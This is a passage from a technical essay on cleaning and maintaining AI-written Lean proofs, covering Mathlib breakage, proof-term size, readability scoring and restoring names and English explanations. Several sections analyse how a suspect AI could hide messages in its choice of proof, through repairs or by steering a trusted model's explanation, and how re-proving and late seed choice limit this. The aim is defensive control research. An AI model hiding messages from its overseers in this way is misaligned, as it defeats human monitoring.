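A proof that passes today may fail with next year's library. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) describes renaming, generalizing and reorganizing as "exceedingly common" in Mathlib. When a theorem is renamed, the old name usually keeps working for several months, and Lean shows a warning that gives the new one. After that, any proof that uses the old name fails.

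To measure how often proofs break, Lu and colleagues took AI-written proofs that passed in Lean 4.19, along with two shortened versions of each, and ran them without repairs in later releases. The table shows how many still passed in Lean 4.29.

| Version of the proof | miniF2F (194 proofs) | PutnamBench (75 proofs) |
|---|---|---|
| AI's original | 140 (72%) | 52 (69%) |
| Shortened by Lean Refactor | 166 (86%) | 43 (57%) |
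| Shortened by ProofOptimizer | 161 (83%) | 42 (56%) |

Shortening made the school-level proofs more durable but the university-level proofs less durable. Failures also clustered at particular Lean updates. Between Lean 4.22 and 4.23, the number of original miniF2F proofs that passed fell from 187 to 151.

No one seems to have run the same test on proof terms, which could do better or worse than scripts. A tactic such as `simp` can give a different result after somebody adds a lemma to the library, and the next command in the script may then fail. Mathlib automatically warns authors about such combinations. A term avoids this problem because it records the steps `simp` found. But it names every lemma `simp` used, so it breaks if the library drops any of those names.

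A program can replace old names with new ones while the library still lists both. If a lemma gains a hypothesis or a definition changes, the repair is harder because a term contains no commands that Lean could run again. *Small Scale Reflection for the Working Lean User* (2024) notes that a maintainer can point to any step in an interactive script and see what remains to be proved there, which isn't possible with a term written as a single block.

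Maintenance can also reintroduce hidden messages, because a suspect AI asked to repair a cleaned proof again chooses among valid proofs. If the specimen needs ten repairs and each can carry 30 bits, together they can carry 300 bits. A trusted prover that works only from the statement can find a new proof for each release without adding hidden messages. This makes strict re-proving the easiest option to maintain, at least for theorems the prover can handle.

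The user could instead keep the proof together with the versions of Lean and Mathlib that it was written for. The proof would still show that the theorem is true, but projects using newer versions couldn't import it. *Towards solid abelian groups* (2023) warns that code left outside Mathlib can become stale and unusable, while the library's community maintains the code in Mathlib.

### The size of exported terms

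Proof terms are much longer than the scripts that produce them. Asher and Pellegrino counted 2.36 million lines of source code in Mathlib. Lean kernel arena's *Test "mathlib"*, which compares programs that check Lean proofs, uses a 5.9-gigabyte export of Mathlib with 112.1 million lines, about 48 for each line of source.

The ratio is only a rough guide, because the two counts come from slightly different versions of Mathlib and a line in an export file usually holds one name or one small part of an expression. According to Reservoir's *A simple declaration exporter for Lean 4*, an export also includes everything the chosen files depend on, so some lines come from Lean's core library.

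Computers can easily process this much data. Lean's official kernel checked the whole export in 34 minutes, and the fastest of the other checkers took 63 seconds. But people would find the export far harder to read than the source.

Ordinary mathematics is readable partly because a short name can stand for a long argument. *Compression is all you need* (2026) measures this with two lengths for each item in Mathlib. The wrapped length is the number of tokens in the item's source code, and the unwrapped length is the number of basic symbols left after expanding every reference. Normalization expands a proof from its wrapped length toward its unwrapped length, though readers can still look up the library lemmas the proof cites.

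### How readable AI proofs are before cleaning

An AI's proof may be hard to read even before it is sanitized. Gu and colleagues describe proofs like the 4,357-line Olympiad solution from the AI prover Seed-Prover as convoluted, full of redundant steps, and reliant on powerful automation where a simple step would do. Readers lose almost nothing when the layout of such a proof is replaced, and removing its redundant steps helps them. Deleting its comments may still be a real loss if they are the only guide to the argument.

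Length alone is poor evidence that an AI has written a proof badly, because formal proofs by people can also be very long. In *Towards solid abelian groups*, 21 lines of ordinary mathematical text became 1,500 to 3,000 lines of Lean, partly because the text left out many details. *FormaTheoria* (2026) reports about 1,452 lines of Lean per page for one group of sources in a very large formalization project.

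AI-generated and human-written proofs differ more clearly in structure. In the AI-generated libraries that Asher and Pellegrino studied, proofs stated an average of 0.81 to 3.22 intermediate results per theorem inside the proof, compared with 0.21 to 0.64 in the human-written libraries. The median AI proof was also longer, at 22 to 49 tokens compared with 10 to 17. Other proofs can't use a fact stated inside one proof, so a human author would often have made it a separate lemma.

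Some of this difference may come from what the proofs are for. Mathlib's community also keeps an archive of one-off proofs that nobody expects to build on, and these average 0.89 intermediate results per theorem, about the same as two of the AI-generated libraries. An AI that has to prove one particular theorem is also writing a one-off proof.

### Measuring quality beyond correctness

A sanitizer's designer would like to measure how much each step reduces a proof's quality. Caldwell (2026), in *ProofJudge*, offers one possible tool, a language model that scores Lean proofs from 1 to 10 in five respects:

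- **Library leverage:** how well the proof uses results that Mathlib already has.
- **Automation fit:** how suitable its automated tactics are.
- **Structural clarity:** how clearly it is organized.
- **Statement quality:** how well the author has stated the theorem.
- **Mathlib conventions:** how closely it follows the library's rules for names and style.

The program combines the scores into one. The model can use up to 20 tool calls to search Mathlib as it stood when the author submitted the proof. In one case, it marked a proof down because the author had reconstructed a result already in Mathlib. The version that Mathlib eventually accepted replaced the whole argument with one line.

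Caldwell tested the method on 218 theorems and other items that their authors had revised before Mathlib accepted them. The model scored the first and final versions separately, with no indication that another version existed. A higher score for the final version counted as agreement with the human reviewers, which guessing would achieve half the time.

| Model | Agreement with reviewers | Cost per pair |
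|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.8% | $1.39 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 75.2% | $0.19 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 70.2% | $0.14 |
| Inkling Small | 69.3% | $0.13 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 68.7% | $0.14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 63.5% | $0.03 |

The scores are noisy. When Caldwell ran the same model again, between a fifth and nearly half of its verdicts changed. Claude Sonnet 5 also helped select the test cases, which may have given it an advantage.

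Nobody appears to have used ProofJudge on sanitized proofs. A designer could score honest proofs before and after each cleaning step, repeating each measurement several times to reduce noise. Statement quality should stay the same, because the sanitizer keeps the user's statement. Names such as `v7` would violate Mathlib's conventions, and a bare proof term would contain no tactics to judge. But the scores reflect what Mathlib's reviewers want from a contribution, which isn't quite what a reader needs to understand an argument.

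### Whether anyone needs to understand the proof

Many mathematicians consider understanding the main product of their work. William Thurston made the best-known case for this view in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, arguing that mathematicians succeed when they help people think more clearly about mathematics. Caldwell reports a similar criticism of AI-written formal proofs, which holds that formalization is valuable because it improves understanding and builds libraries for future work, not because it confirms a statement is correct. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) notes that mathematicians may disagree about which proof is more elegant, and that the right amount of detail depends on the reader.

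People who hold this view would miss most of what they wanted if they learned only whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. Strict re-proving would give them an argument to study, but that argument might lack the idea that made the AI's proof interesting.

A proof can also be useful when nobody understands it. In 2000, Stephen Wolfram used an automatic prover to show that all the laws of Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not", follow from a single short axiom. The proof has 307 steps. In *Who Can Understand the Proof?*, Wolfram writes that nobody, himself included, has made much progress in understanding it in 25 years. He would like somebody to succeed, but he says that for many purposes it is enough to know that the theorem is true.

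Engineers often want a proof only to know that their code is correct. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) describes 1,054 machine-checked proofs about programs, with a median length of 104 lines. The longest has 1,167 lines and is about a 55-line program. The program's owner probably doesn't want to study that proof, so removing its comments and names does little harm. But the owner will need a new proof when the code changes, so maintenance matters more than readability.

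I think understanding matters most for results like the Riemann hypothesis, where people hope to reuse the proof's ideas elsewhere. For those results, the sanitizer should restore what it can.

### Why restored text adds no choice for the AI

After cleaning a proof, the user can run a second trusted program that makes it easier to read. Suppose this program reads only the cleaned proof q and adds some text g(q). If two of the AI's proofs lead to the same q, they also lead to the same g(q). The number of distinct outputs therefore stays the same, and so does the capacity:

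log₂ |{(q, g(q))}| = log₂ |{q}|

The normalized specimen can carry 30 bits with or without the added text, even if that text is a hundred pages long. After strict re-proving, it can carry zero bits either way.

The added text may also depend on random numbers, as it does when a language model writes it. If the AI can't predict or influence those numbers, they are independent of its choice of proof, so adding the text still doesn't increase the mutual information between that choice and the output.

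The argument fails if the second program reads anything the sanitizer removed. For example, a program that restored the AI's "best" comments would let the AI choose the text again.

### Restoring names and commands by fixed rules

The variables `a` and `b` and the hypotheses `ha` and `hb` in the little theorem come from the user's own statement, so the sanitizer can keep those names in the proof. It can name other variables by type, such as `n1` for the first natural number and `h1` for the first hypothesis.

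Helper lemmas can be named after their statements, as is already the convention in Mathlib. For example, the lemma that `a < b` implies `a ≤ b` is called `le_of_lt`, for "less than or equal, from less than". A program can build such names from the symbols in a statement and add a number if two lemmas would otherwise share a name.

In 2020, Pengyu Nie and colleagues presented Roosterize, which uses neural networks to suggest names for lemmas in Coq. It reads each lemma's statement both as the author wrote it and in its elaborated form. A current language model could also suggest names from a cleaned statement.

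Notation is easy to restore. Lean's printer can apply the trusted library's notation to the proof term, printing `And a b` as `a ∧ b` whichever form the AI wrote.

A program can also turn a proof term back into a script. For a simple term, it can write `apply` for each rule that splits the claim and `exact` for each hypothesis that proves a part. For the little theorem, this produces the same five commands as the original script, but the AI's choice of commands doesn't affect the result. A maintainer can again inspect what remains to be proved after each command. For longer proofs, the program can try a fixed list of tactics on each part and use the first that works, which would replace many small steps with one.

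The restored file can also follow the library's style rules. Mathlib automatically checks line length, spacing and other details, so its contributors already accept many of the limits that a sanitizer imposes. Mathlib also requires a copyright header and a short summary at the top of most files. The sanitizer deletes the AI's summary, but a program can write a new one from the names and statements of the main theorems.

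### Rendering the proof in English

A program can also translate a proof into English with fixed templates. Each kind of step has its own sentence:

| Part of the proof | Sentence |
|---|---|
| `And.intro` | "We prove the two halves of this claim separately." |
| A hypothesis `h` | "This is assumption h." |
| A library lemma | "This follows from the lemma," followed by its name and statement. |

With a few words added to connect the steps, the proof of the little theorem would read: "We have to prove *a* and (*b* and *a*). The first half is assumption ha. The second half is *b* and *a*. Its first half is assumption hb, and its second half is assumption ha."

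Every word comes from the templates, the trusted library or the user's statement, so the AI can't insert a sentence of its own. But this method treats every step alike. A proof term with 10,000 parts would become thousands of sentences, with nothing to show the reader which ones contain the main idea.

### Explanations by a trusted model

A language model can do better by summarizing routine steps and explaining the important ones. Like a model that shortens proofs, it should read only the cleaned proof, have no web access and come from a different developer than the suspect AI.

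Although the explanation adds no capacity, it can make a hidden message easier for people to read. The normalized specimen has 2^30 versions, or about a billion. Suppose one version in a million leads the trusted model to use a certain phrase in its explanation. If the AI can run the same model, it can try about a million versions and submit one that produces the phrase. The AI is choosing among the same billion proofs, but its message appears in plain English instead of in a pattern of lemmas.

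The user can make this much harder by choosing the model's random seed, or the model itself, after the AI has submitted its proof. Strict re-proving prevents it completely, because the trusted model then explains a proof the AI did not choose. Templates are less vulnerable than a model because they can produce only a limited range of sentences.

The trusted model may also make honest mistakes in its English explanations, which the kernel can't check. Readers can catch some of these mistakes if the model links each paragraph to the part of the proof it describes.

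Some proofs may remain obscure however well the model writes. Wolfram's proof is hard to understand because most of the results it relies on don't seem to correspond to anything mathematicians have studied before. It has no misleading names or untidy layout to clean up. Wolfram considers naming pieces of the proof and memorizing them, but sees little point unless the pieces connect to ideas that are useful elsewhere.

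A trusted model also can't recover information that was only in the AI's comments, such as why it chose one approach or which others had failed. The user could ask the AI whether the trusted model's explanation is right and accept only "yes" or "no". Each answer could carry at most one bit if it arrives at a fixed time, whereas the specimen's original comments could carry 7,884 bits.
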